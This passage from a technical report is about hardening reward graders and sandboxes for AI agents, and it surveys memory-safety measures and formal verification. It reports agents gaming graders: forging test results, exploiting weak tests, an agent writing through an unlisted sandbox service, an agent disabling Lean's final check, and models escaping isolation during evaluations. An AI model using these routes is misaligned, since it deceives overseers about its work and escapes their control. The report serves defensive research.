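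The separate environment also blocked less in practice than in the model. TLC found that it blocks I1, I3 and I4 completely, but some recorded exploits under those conditions would still have worked. The model treats a declared file as a single harmless object, but a real file can carry a payload, as the Lean submission did. The model also treats the public web as open to everyone, so it does not capture answers leaked there.

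The figures for network blocking and system-call restrictions are low because most exploits in the corpus were local. They don't show that an agent with internet access is safe. The run with the billing records, for example, depended on a download. Using a fresh environment for each run removed no exploits from this corpus, so the case for resets depends on other evidence, such as the program with a Python side and a C side.

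This comparison did not test combinations of mechanisms, which real sandboxes use. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do machine learning engineering, reports that partial defences failed against scripted attacks, while a combination of defences blocked both attack routes in the study.

### What still gets past a separate grader

The 82–95% figures describe exploits that agents had already used, and a new attacker can adapt to the separation. Zeng and colleagues measured this on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They moved the grader to its own sandbox, then let a weaker model repair it repeatedly while another copy attacked it. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model from Anthropic, attacked each version. Its success rates per attempt were:

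| What the attacker was given | Original grader | Separate grader | Separate and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Publicly documented exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The grader's source code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation stopped most of the documented exploits but did little to stop an attacker that could read the grader's code. Public benchmarks often publish that code, so this attacker, shown in the last row, may be the realistic case for them. The repairs reduced the model's success rate on honest attempts only slightly, from 93.1% to 91.2%.

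A separate environment is still vulnerable because it usually has to run the agent's code. SWE-bench's harness, for example, applies the agent's patch in a fresh container and reads the results from the test log. A patch can add a settings file that the test runner loads automatically, and code in that file can overwrite every test result. SplitBench avoids this by splitting the grader in two. An adapter runs the agent's code on the test inputs and returns its outputs. A separate program, the Oracle, holds the expected answers outside that environment and compares the outputs with them.

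If a task asks the agent to add stepped slices to a small programming language, the adapter evaluates `"abcdef"[::2]` and the Oracle checks that the result is "ace". The Oracle ignores forged messages that the tests passed. The values must arrive in a fixed format within size limits, and a submission that makes the Oracle crash or run out of memory fails the test.

Houlamy and colleagues used coding agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks to SplitBench from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer software tasks. On the same submissions, SplitBench and the original graders agreed 98.7% of the time. The original graders accepted 230 of 429 attacks written for the conversions. SplitBench accepted none, because the researchers included a conversion only after it rejected the attacks written for it.

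In a later, more informative test, an attacker with the adapter and the Oracle's code, but without the expected answers, completed 168 attempts, and 42 passed without solving the task. Of these, 33 exploited weak tests that the conversions had inherited. In one task, the agent must count the tokens in a dataset, but the test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file, so the attacker submitted every number below ten million. Five more passes relied on public answers, three used code that took over the adapter and faked the required behaviour, and one used an answer left in a comment in the Oracle's code. No pass came from a flaw in SplitBench itself, but the instructions forbade attacks on the container and the network controls, so the test did not cover those parts of the trusted base.

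SplitBench can't grade speed, because the agent's code controls the environment where a timer would have to run. The GPU kernel graders described earlier would need a different design. For regression tests, which check that old features keep working, 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions still accept the test runner's report. An agent can forge that report, but it must still return correct values for the new feature.

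### What each kind of sandbox must trust

All of these designs depend on the sandbox working, so the software that enforces it is part of the trusted base. The amount of that software depends on the type of sandbox.

| Sandbox | How it separates programs | What must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Process with its own user account | The operating system's kernel gives it separate memory and limited file access | The whole kernel, all privileged programs and the permission settings |
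| Container | The kernel gives a group of processes its own view of files, processes and devices | The shared kernel, the container software and its configuration |
| Virtual machine | Each sandbox runs its own kernel on simulated hardware | The hypervisor, which manages the virtual machines, its virtual devices and the processor |
| Separation kernel | A very small kernel divides the machine into compartments joined only by configured channels | That kernel, its configuration and the hardware |

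All containers on a machine share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can expose them all, as *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) explains. Google's gVisor reduces the risk by handling a container's system calls in a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than a full virtual machine's because gVisor still relies on the host's operating system.

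The case for virtual machines is that they depend on a narrower interface. *CAP-VMs* (2022) argues that this makes the hypervisor simpler and harder to compromise than a shared kernel. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a coding-agent sandbox built on stripped-down virtual machines, makes a similar argument but adds that security also depends on the implementation. A separation kernel takes this simplification further. One small kernel, seL4, has a machine-checked proof, but its configuration can still give the agent a channel it shouldn't have.

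Houlamy and colleagues argue that a stronger sandbox would not have stopped most known attacks on graders, because those attacks used access that the benchmark had granted. The 2% figure for system-call restrictions supports this. For most existing benchmarks, then, moving the answers and the verdict out of the agent's reach is a better first step than replacing containers with virtual machines. The type of sandbox matters more once agents can attack the sandbox itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 and compromised systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. The incident is strong evidence that the services supporting a sandbox belong to the trusted base.

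An inventory of resources compiled only from a task's files can easily omit services that the agent can use. In one SkillsBench run that Zheng and colleagues examined, an agent used the sandbox provider's management service, which appears in none of the task's files, to place a file in a directory where the agent had no permission to write. The grader rejected the file, and the agent received no credit.

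## Ruling out memory errors by language, compiler and hardware

A separate environment doesn't stop the nine-value submission in the scoring example, so something has to check where the grader itself writes. The programming language, compiler, memory allocator or processor can do this, but they enforce different boundaries. Several would miss this overflow because it stays inside the record.

### Kinds of memory error

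An out-of-bounds access reads or writes past either end of a block of memory, so it can reveal an answer or change a score.

A use after free happens when a program follows a pointer to a block it has already returned to the memory allocator. Suppose the grader freed its record after one submission, and the allocator reused that block for the next submission. Any code that followed the old pointer to `score` would read a number the agent had chosen.

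An uninitialised read returns whatever an earlier use left in memory. In this way, a candidate kernel could obtain reference answers that a grader had left in GPU memory.

### Rust's rules and its bounds checks

Rust is a systems language that competes with C and C++. Every value in a Rust program has one owner, and the compiler inserts code to free the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Passing ownership to another variable makes the old one unusable. Other code can borrow the value through a reference. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (Elibol, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) summarises the rule that a value may have one mutable reference or any number of immutable ones, but not both at once. The compiler also rejects any reference that could outlive its value, and any read of a variable that the program might not have set.

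In safe Rust, these rules exclude use after free and uninitialised reads. They also exclude data races, in which two threads access the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes. The compiler enforces all this before the program runs, so most of it adds no work at run time. Array indexes often depend on the input, however, so the compiler adds a run-time check when it can't prove that an index is in range.

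The scoring example looks like this in Rust:

```rust
struct Record { result: [i32; 8], score: i32 }

fn grade(r: &mut Record, value: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    r.score = count_correct(value);
    for i in 0..value.len() {
        r.result[i] = value[i];      // stops here when i is 8
    }
    r.score
}
```

The parameter `value` carries its own length, so the function can't receive a count that doesn't match the data. With nine values, the bounds check fails before the ninth write and the program panics, which normally ends it. The score still holds the number that `count_correct` returned. Rust's bounds check would also catch an out-of-bounds access caused by the flawed size check, but Rust would not correct the arithmetic, since 32-bit multiplication wraps by default in optimised builds.

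Programmers can bypass these rules in an `unsafe` block, which permits raw pointers, unchecked indexing and calls to C functions. The programmer then has to guarantee what the compiler doesn't check, including the safety of any C code called, because the Rust compiler can't inspect it.

Bounds checks can slow heavily used code. Elibol and colleagues found that unoptimised checks added 17–22% to the running time of GPU kernels for matrix multiplication and attention, two of the main operations in language models. When their compiler removed the checks it could prove redundant and moved others out of the inner loops, the kernels ran as fast as unchecked versions.

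### Hardening C and C++

Most existing C code will not move to Rust soon, but a compiler can add checks to it. A stack protector places a secret value between a function's local arrays and its return address, and stops the program if that value has changed when the function ends. It would not detect the grader's overflow, which changes only the neighbouring score. Fortified library functions check the size of a copy when the compiler knows the size of the destination, but they would not protect the grader because it copies with its own loop.

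Clang, a widely used C compiler, has an option that does catch this overflow. The declaration of `result` gives its length, so the compiler can add a check that compares every index with 8. If the grader passed `result` to a helper function as a plain pointer, the length would not be passed with it, and the compiler could not add the check there. Other options fill local variables with zeros, which prevents some uninitialised reads. Each check adds a few instructions. None of these options makes C memory-safe, and in particular they do not prevent use after free.

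A hardened allocator works on existing programs too. Scudo, Android's default allocator, surrounds some blocks of memory with guard pages, which no code may access. An overflow that reaches a guard page crashes the program, but one that stays inside the block goes unnoticed.

### CHERI

CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, moves the check into the processor. It replaces each pointer with a capability, which contains an address, the bounds of the memory it may reach, and permissions such as read or write. A hidden tag marks valid capabilities, and ordinary writes clear the tag, so a program can't forge a capability from plain numbers. The processor checks the bounds at every access. To stop use after free, the system also has to find and revoke old capabilities to freed memory before reusing it. CHERI does not prevent uninitialised reads.

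On a 64-bit machine a capability takes 16 bytes, twice as much as an ordinary pointer, so programs with many pointers need more memory and cache. Code that still uses ordinary pointers is checked only against the coarse bounds of the region it runs in. Mainstream server processors and GPUs don't implement CHERI, so most training systems can't use it today.

By default, CHERI compilers set a pointer's bounds to the whole object. The pointer `r` therefore covers all 36 bytes of the record, and the ninth write, which starts at byte 32, is legal. A stricter compiler option narrows the bounds to the individual field and catches that write, but it breaks C programs that deliberately use a pointer to a field to reach the structure around it.

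The table compares the defences on the two submissions from the scoring example, assuming that the compiler keeps the writes in order.

| Defence | When it acts | Nine values, original grader | 2^30 values, flawed size check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Score changes | Score changes, then a probable crash |
| Rust, or Clang's array check | Before each indexed write | Stops before the score changes | Stops before the score changes |
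| Guard page after the record | When a write reaches the page | Score changes | Score changes, then a crash |
| CHERI, default bounds | At each memory access | Score changes | Score changes, then a crash at the tenth write |
| CHERI, field bounds | At each memory access | Stops before the score changes | Stops before the score changes |

In the two rows that end in a certain crash after the score has changed, the defence helps only if the harness fails closed.

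### Evidence from large codebases

Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory-safety errors. The Chromium project, which develops the code behind Google's Chrome browser, reported the same share for its high- and critical-severity bugs in 2020. Both codebases consisted largely of C and C++.

Google has since written much of Android's new system code in Rust. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The number of memory-error vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), which an increase in other bugs would not explain.

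Vander Stoep also compares vulnerability densities. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The Rust estimate rests on a single bug, and because the code is fairly new, others may be undiscovered. Ten more would raise the density to 2.2 per million, still more than 400 times lower than for C and C++. The comparison isn't controlled, since the older code had different authors and more years of scrutiny, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

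The one bug was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image library. Google caught it before public release, and Scudo's guard pages would have made it impossible to exploit. The guard pages also turned a silent overflow into a crash, but the crash report didn't clearly identify the cause, which slowed the response.

About 4% of Android's Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, is inside `unsafe` blocks. At the rate seen in C and C++ code, those lines alone would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests that `unsafe` blocks get more scrutiny and that most of Rust's checks still apply inside them.

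### Memory flaws in the software that runs models

The software that runs language models is younger than Android and contains a lot of C, C++ and GPU code. Public records from 2025 and 2026 describe memory flaws at almost every stage.

llama.cpp, a popular C and C++ program for running models on ordinary computers, loads them from a file format called GGUF. In July 2025, GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability catalogue, listed an integer overflow in the function that parses those files. Eight months later, NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, described another in the same function. The wrapped number produced too small a buffer, and the next read from the file wrote at least 528 bytes past its end. The July fix had missed this part of the code. In a third case, which GCVE (2026) lists, a size calculation could return 4 megabytes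 for an array that needed exabytes, so the memory check passed. The flawed repair in the scoring example fails in the same way.

Plain text can also trigger an overflow. NVD's *CVE-2025-52566 Detail* describes a mix-up between signed and unsigned numbers in llama.cpp's tokeniser, which splits text into the units a model processes. Carefully chosen text could make the tokeniser write past the end of a buffer. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp b4882–b9058 Buffer Overflow in KV Cache State Restore* (2026) reports that a flaw in the code that restores a saved session could corrupt the model's weights. An attacker would first need permission to write to the directory that holds the saved files.

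Ollama, another program for running models locally, is written in Go, a memory-safe language that normally stops a program on an out-of-bounds access. But Ollama read past the end of a buffer when a model file declared more data than it contained (NVD, *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*). Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, traced it in *Bleeding Llama* (2026) to the one place where Ollama used Go's `unsafe` package. The read could expose other users' prompts and secret keys. The fix compares the declared number of elements with the actual buffer size. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet.

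Inference servers, which answer requests for a model's output, inherit faults from their libraries. vLLM is a widely used server written mostly in Python. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* describes how PyTorch 2.8.0 switched off its integrity checks for sparse arrays by default, after which a malformed array in a request to vLLM could cause an out-of-bounds write. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* describes an overflow in an image decoder in the OpenCV and FFmpeg libraries. Operating systems place memory at random addresses so that attackers must guess where data lies, but an error message from vLLM revealed one address and cut the number of guesses from 4 billion to about eight. This made the overflow much easier to exploit. Other defences that rely on a secret, including stack protectors, are also weakened if the secret leaks.

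Old code can still contain undiscovered memory errors. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) reports two memory-corruption flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, at least one of them more than five years old. A new Trail of Bits employee found them with a standard code-scanning tool and some manual analysis. The amount of stack memory the server reserved depended on the structure of the incoming request, so a request of about 3 megabytes could crash it. The employee tried to turn the crash into control of the server but failed. NVIDIA's fix moved the data to the heap and returned an error if the allocation failed.

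None of these records describes a learning agent using a flaw to gain reward, but an agent's output can easily reach the same code. If a language model grades the agent, that model's tokeniser processes the agent's text. If the task is to train a model, the grader may have to load a model file that the agent wrote.

### Where a change of language stops helping

Rewriting a server in Rust does not change its GPU kernels. Elibol and colleagues explain that the CPU passes raw pointers to the GPU at launch, so Rust's ownership guarantees do not extend to the GPU. According to Drehwald and Aspuru-Guzik (2026), programmers who wanted Rust on the GPU had to choose between a language tied to one vendor and unsafe raw pointers. Their compiler work, described in *GPU Offload in Rust*, is one attempt to remove the need to choose.

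Elibol and colleagues' system, cuTile Rust, divides an output array into separate pieces before a kernel launches, so no two parts of the kernel can write to the same piece. It is in early use as an optional feature of two Rust programs for running models. Of the 25 kernels in the team's own inference engine, 22 fitted the safe rules, and the other three needed a total of six one-line `unsafe` blocks.

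According to *GPU-Fuzz* (2026), an out-of-bounds write on a GPU can also change a kernel's own instructions, because GPUs allow memory to be both writable and executable. Ordinary operating systems usually prevent this.

Existing kernels appear to have many faults. *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026) combined a language model with a program verifier to examine 740 implementations containing 1,370 kernels. It reported potential memory or threading bugs in 78.6% and established safety, under stated assumptions, for 11.4%. Of the 740 implementations, 648 were generated solutions to KernelBench tasks, so the result is stronger evidence about machine-written kernels than about established libraries. Some of the reported bugs may also occur only with inputs that no caller would send.

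One of their examples resembles the overflow in the scoring example. A kernel loads eight numbers at a time from an array that may hold only one. If the array is part of a larger block, the seven extra reads stay inside that block, and a tool that checks only the block's bounds does not detect them. *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (2026) likewise found systematic gaps in Compute Sanitizer, NVIDIA's standard run-time checker.

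This matters for kernel graders because PyTorch takes large blocks of GPU memory and divides them among its arrays. Keeping the reference answers allocated until the comparison ends, the fix described earlier, stops a candidate from receiving that memory as its own, but the candidate can still read past its own array into the answers. Rewriting the grader in Rust wouldn't prevent this, because the agent writes the kernel and can write it in CUDA. Running the candidate in a separate process that never holds the answers would.

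### Rewrite, harden or isolate

Chromium's Rule of 2 is a guideline that allows a component at most two of three properties: it handles untrusted input, it is written in an unsafe language, and it runs with high privilege. A grader always handles untrusted input, and the power to set a reward can be treated as high privilege. By this rule, a grader written in C should either be rewritten in a safe language or lose the power to set the reward.

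Rewriting makes most sense for small components that parse untrusted data. Chromium has replaced its parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions, and a grader's input code is often smaller than any of these. Repeated flaws in one llama.cpp function also suggest that fixing size calculations one at a time is unreliable. The main risk is that a rewrite changes behaviour, so an engineer should run the old and new graders on stored submissions and investigate every difference. Android's memory vulnerabilities fell mainly because new code was safer, which suggests that large old codebases don't need a complete rewrite.

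Hardening suits code that will stay in C or C++. It needs few changes to the source and can expose unknown bugs, as Scudo did. But it turns some overflows into crashes, which the harness must count as failures.

Isolation is the practical choice for code that is too large to rewrite, such as PyTorch or an image decoder, and for any code the agent supplies. It limits what a memory error can affect but does not remove the error. In the scoring example, putting the whole C grader in a virtual machine would not help, because the overflow could still overwrite the score inside it. The C code should only parse the submission and pass the values out to a separate program, which should check that there are at most eight values and compute the score.

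## Proving that a component meets its specification

A bounds check stops a bad write when the program attempts it, while a proof can show in advance that no input leads to one. A proof can also show that the score is correct, which a bounds check can't do. The scoring example is short enough to prove by hand, using the same steps that verification tools follow on larger programs.

### A proof of the grader

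A function's specification usually has two parts. The precondition is what the caller must guarantee, and the postcondition is what the function then guarantees in return. For the grader with the direct comparison, they could read as follows:

```c
/* Precondition:  r points to a whole record, value points to n readable
                  values, and the two do not overlap.
   Postcondition: if n > 8, the function returns 0 and changes no memory.
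                  Otherwise the first n results equal the n values, score
                  holds the number correct, the function returns that
                  number, and no other memory has changed. */
int32_t grade(struct record *r, uint32_t n, const int32_t *value)
{
    if (n > 8)
        return 0;
    r->score = count_correct(n, value);
    for (uint32_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        /* Invariant: i <= n, the first i results equal the first i values,
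           score holds the number correct, and nothing else has changed. */
        r->result[i] = value[i];
    return r->score;
}
```

The precondition sets no limit on n because the agent chooses n. If it included "n is at most 8", the original grader could be proved correct despite its flaw, since the proof would cover only callers that send at most eight values. The harness must check that a submission declaring n values contains that many. Ollama lacked such a check, which caused the leak described earlier. The two blocks must not overlap because a write to `result` could otherwise change an answer before the loop had copied it.

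The difficult part of most such proofs is the loop. A loop invariant is a statement that is true every time the program is about to test the loop's condition. Proving it takes two steps, and a third step uses it:

1. At the start, i is 0. The loop has copied nothing and the function has just stored the score, so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose the invariant holds and i is less than n. The comparison at the top has established that n is at most 8, so i is at most 7. The write lands inside the array, makes `result[i]` equal to `value[i]` and leaves the score alone. After i goes up by one, the invariant holds again.
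3. The loop ends when i is no longer less than n. The invariant includes i ≤ n, so i equals n, and the rest of the invariant becomes the postcondition.

The loop does end, because n − i falls by one on each pass.

The second step contains the obligation that matters for security, which is that every write has an index from 0 to 7. For the original grader, the tool would have to show that i < n implies i ≤ 7 with no information about n. That is false for n = 9 and i = 8, and many tools would report those values as a counterexample.

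The proof uses only the specification of `count_correct`, which is that the function returns the number of correct answers and changes nothing. A separate proof has to show that the function's code meets this specification. Engineers can therefore verify a large program one function at a time.

### The flawed check and the choice of integers

Whether the flawed check, `n * 4 > 32`, passes the proof depends on how the tool models multiplication. Besides the two models described earlier, some tools use a third:

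| Model of n × 4 | What holds after the check | Is every index at most 7? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, with wraparound | The remainder of 4n after division by 2^32 is at most 32 | No: n = 2^30 and i = 8 is a counterexample |
| Unbounded | 4n is at most 32, so n is at most 8 | Yes |
| Unbounded, with a duty to show that every product fits in 32 bits | The proof fails at the check, because 4 × 2^30 does not fit | The tool rejects the program first |

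Requiring proof that every product fits in its integer type is strict, because it rejects even harmless wraparound. Engineers often want this strictness for size calculations.

Verus, a verifier for Rust, follows this policy for ordinary arithmetic in code that will run. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, has an integer type with no upper limit. Its compiler implements that type with numbers that grow as needed, so the proof is sound for the Dafny program. The danger is that an engineer will copy a C function into Dafny, use the unlimited type and treat the result as a proof about the C code. Dafny also has fixed-width types, which would expose the bug.

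### Choosing a method

Model checking, the method that TLC applied to BenchShield's model, suits questions about the order of events, such as whether a harness could read a score after a timeout but before the grader has finished. The consultancy Thoughtworks cites Amazon Web Services' use of TLA+ to check how its DynamoDB database copies data and handles failures. The model in that case, like BenchShield's, is separate from the code.

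Some model checkers work on C code directly. They unroll each loop a fixed number of times and turn the program into one formula about bits, which a solver tries to satisfy. Nine passes are enough to find the billion-value submission in the flawed repair. The correct grader never needs more than eight passes, so the same check is a full proof for that program. A full proof isn't possible this way for programs with long or unlimited loops.

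Automatic program verifiers such as Dafny, Verus and SPARK, which works on a subset of Ada, can handle loops of any length. The programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and invariants in the code, and the tool passes the resulting proof obligations to a solver. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that users often still have to supply loop invariants and other hints, and that most developers have never learned the logic involved. When the solver gives up, the statement may be false, a hint may be missing, or the problem may be too hard for the solver. These tools are the natural choice for a grader or the input code of a harness.

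A proof assistant can express almost any mathematical statement, but someone has to supply the proof. A small program inside the assistant then checks each step, so there can be less code to trust than with a large solver. Proof assistants suit components that many systems depend on, such as operating systems and compilers. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a C compiler proved correct in Rocq, among the first major successes of the approach. CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny. An engineer who compiles a verified C grader with CompCert does not have to trust an unverified compiler for most of the translation.

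### From an abstract model to running code

Refinement connects a simple description of a system to the code that runs. A program refines a description if the description allows everything the program can do. For the grader, the description could leave out memory, bytes and loops and define a function on lists that returns 0 if the list has more than eight values and otherwise returns the number of correct answers.

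The proof first defines how the 36 bytes of the record represent a list and a score. It then shows that whenever the C function starts in a state that matches the description, it also ends in a state that matches. An overflow that changed the score would end in a state with no match, so the proof rules it out. The C function also can't do anything that the description can never do, such as return a score of 9.

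Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, ran into a problem because this link was missing. Monad agrees on the order of transactions before it runs them, so the balances it checks when accepting a transaction may be three blocks old. In July 2025 the company proved in Rocq that every accepted transaction would still be able to pay its fee. The proof covered a model of the balance checks and assumed seven properties of the rest of the execution system.

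Programmers then wrote the checks in C++. A recently merged feature had changed what reading a balance meant, but the change was poorly documented, and the new code read balances incorrectly. A node on the test network crashed when a transaction could not pay its fee. The developers fixed the bug long before the public launch and later proved that the C++ function was equivalent to the model. Category Labs believes this second proof would have caught the bug.

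### seL4

The best-known refinement proof is for seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating system kernel reduced to a few basic services. Its developers, at the Australian research centre NICTA, completed the main proof in 2009 with the proof assistant Isabelle. They proved that a more detailed executable design refined an abstract specification of what each system call should do, and then that the C code refined that design. These proofs establish functional correctness, which rules out buffer overflows, use after free and any other behaviour in the C code that differs from the specification.

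Later proofs built on this one. The integrity theorem shows that a program can't change data unless the system's configuration gives it permission, directly or through another program. For a grader in its own seL4 compartment, that is close to the guarantee an engineer would want, provided the configuration gives the agent no route to the score. The team also used a tool to compare the compiled instructions with the meaning of the C code, one function at a time, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted.

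The proofs assume that the hardware behaves as modelled and that the start-up code and hand-written assembly are correct. They also assume that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly and that no attached device bypasses the kernel to write to memory. A machine whose GPU can write directly to main memory needs separate protection to make that last assumption hold.

The original work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

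seL4 is now open source, and a foundation maintains it along with its proofs. Functional correctness proofs exist for versions that run on Arm, x86 and RISC-V processors, but fewer of those versions have the integrity proof or the link to the binary. As of 2025, the proofs did not cover the version that runs on several processor cores at once. Someone who wants to rely on seL4 therefore has to check which theorems apply to the exact configuration in use.

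### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, reported proofs for far more software than any earlier project had covered. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

The project got its specifications from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs open-source libraries on huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes. Each library has one or more entry points for this purpose, which are short programs that take a block of bytes and pass it to the library. A fuzzing tool can run an entry point on only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The theorem makes the same claim about all of them:

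> For every input x smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally when it runs on x.

There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs. "Exits normally" here means exiting without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). An assertion is a condition that the programmer writes into the code, and the program stops if it is false.

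Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them. The theorems are about compiled programs for RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. Each program is single-threaded and statically linked, so its binary includes all the library code it needs. A mathematical model includes the processor, the relevant behaviour of Linux and a fixed memory budget. Anthropic said the work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes. The total length given in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) works out at an average of about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 entry points, several times the length of the original proof of seL4.

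That comparison reflects how verbose the machine-written proofs are, and perhaps how many small steps a proof about individual instructions needs. It doesn't mean the theorems are stronger. The seL4 proof specifies what every system call must do, while a no-crash theorem leaves most of a library's behaviour open and would hold even for a parser that ignored its input and returned nothing.

RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that the work also exposed hundreds of faults. In one decompression routine, a counter could fall below zero and cause an out-of-bounds write. An out-of-bounds read appeared only after a particular sequence of file operations. A bug in an image decoder needed an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzing had missed it, partly because fuzzing tools mostly try small inputs. The theorem would not cover a similar bug that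 needed a 65 MB input. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, and a logic error that made it possible to bypass a restriction on loading files.

Claude patched the faults and proved theorems about the patched programs, so some of the theorems don't apply to the versions people had already installed. The figure of 239 is not a success rate, because Anthropic is publishing specifications for other targets that it could not prove. It is releasing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, along with previously unpublished trusted components, and has invited others to check them.

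### What a no-crash theorem would mean for a grader

Suppose an engineer wrote a fuzz entry point for the scoring example and obtained the same kind of theorem. Given nine values, the original grader exits normally and returns 1,000,000. The theorem would rule this out only if its definition of a memory error included a write from one field of a record into the next. Whether CHERI catches the overflow depends on the same distinction.

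A better approach is to put the specification into the entry point:

```c
int32_t s = grade(&r, n, value);
assert(s == (n > 8 ? 0 : count_correct(n, value)));
```

Now "no failed assertion" means that the score is right, or at least that it agrees with `count_correct`. A weaker assertion that the score is between 0 and 8 would catch a planted 1,000,000 but not a planted 8. The two assertions differ by one line of code, but proving the weaker one would not show that the score is right.

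The earlier cases suggest that this matters more than memory safety for graders, because agents have mostly gained reward from logic errors and leaks. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A theorem that rules out only those failures will miss most logic bugs too, unless someone has written the intended rule as an assertion.

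The model's limits also matter. Most training clusters use x86 or Arm processors, and a theorem about a RISC-V binary does not prove anything about the same library compiled for another processor. It is still good evidence, because many memory errors in the source code would appear in both binaries. The model does not cover programs that run many threads or load libraries at runtime, as PyTorch does. The 64 MB limit is easier to handle, because a harness can reject larger submissions.

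### Proofs for Arm and x86 binaries

Two other projects from 2026 concern the processors that most people use. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code verified the encryption code in libsignal, the library behind the Signal messaging app, as compiled for Arm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, AI agents first wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, its memory and the behaviour of Linux processes. People and agents then worked together to draft specifications of the cryptography, which led to about 1.2 million lines of Lean. Another 5.3 million lines connect the binary to those specifications.

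This theorem is much closer to functional correctness than the no-crash theorems are. However, agents wrote the definitions of the processor and the operating system, and an error in those definitions could mean that the theorem holds for the model but not for a real phone. Tom's Hardware therefore goes too far in calling programs with such proofs practically bulletproof.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering a Linux process from start to finish as it runs a statically linked x86 program. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 believe it is the first published proof of this kind for x86, whose instruction set is notably harder to model than that of RISC-V. They used AI models guided by human experts. So far they have demonstrated the proof on one binary, and they aim to develop a method that others can reuse.

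Leip gives the main argument for verifying binaries. The compiler no longer has to be trusted, and a single model of the processor covers programs from any language, including hand-written machine code. The drawback is that the theorem applies to one exact sequence of bytes, so it doesn't cover the program that a newer compiler produces from the same source code.

### The price of a proof

Until recently, writing proofs took the most effort. An undated article by the verification company Galois, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Anthropic's coding agent was new, found that the agent could complete many complex proof steps but needed a person to manage the project. Models have improved considerably on the CLEVER benchmark, which has 161 problems that each describe a small function in English. The model must write a formal specification in Lean, prove it equivalent to a reference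 specification written by a person, implement the function and prove the implementation correct. The best systems in the original evaluation completed one problem.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three newer agents on CLEVER, and the best completed up to 59 problems, as scored by the benchmark's own rules. They ran under different conditions, without the original ten-minute limit, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. On problems whose specifications and other fixed parts were sound, the agents' end-to-end success rates ranged from 75% to 96%.

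Category Labs' fee proof for a real system took four person-weeks by hand in 2025, and the company estimates that the same proof would now take less than one. It has not tested this estimate by repeating the work, and it also reports that agents often need days to finish a proof with little supervision.

Reviewers can use a machine-written proof without trusting whatever wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. This holds only if the reviewer controls the checker and its settings, which was not the case in the Terminal-Bench 3 run where the agent switched off Lean's final check. Lean also accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof, with only a warning, and lets a file declare new assumptions as axioms. Sosso and colleagues therefore searched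 for both in proofs that the benchmark's harness didn't cover.

### Getting the specification right

CLEVER's specifications did much worse than the proofs. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. The specifications in this published benchmark were short descriptions of small functions, written by people who knew Lean. An earlier check that ran generated tests against the specifications had flagged only 18 entries.

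Many of the reference specifications left some behaviour unconstrained, so a wrong implementation could satisfy them. Others were impossible to satisfy, which exposed a further flaw in CLEVER's scoring. Any two impossible specifications are logically equivalent, so a model could earn credit for matching an impossible reference with an impossible specification of its own.

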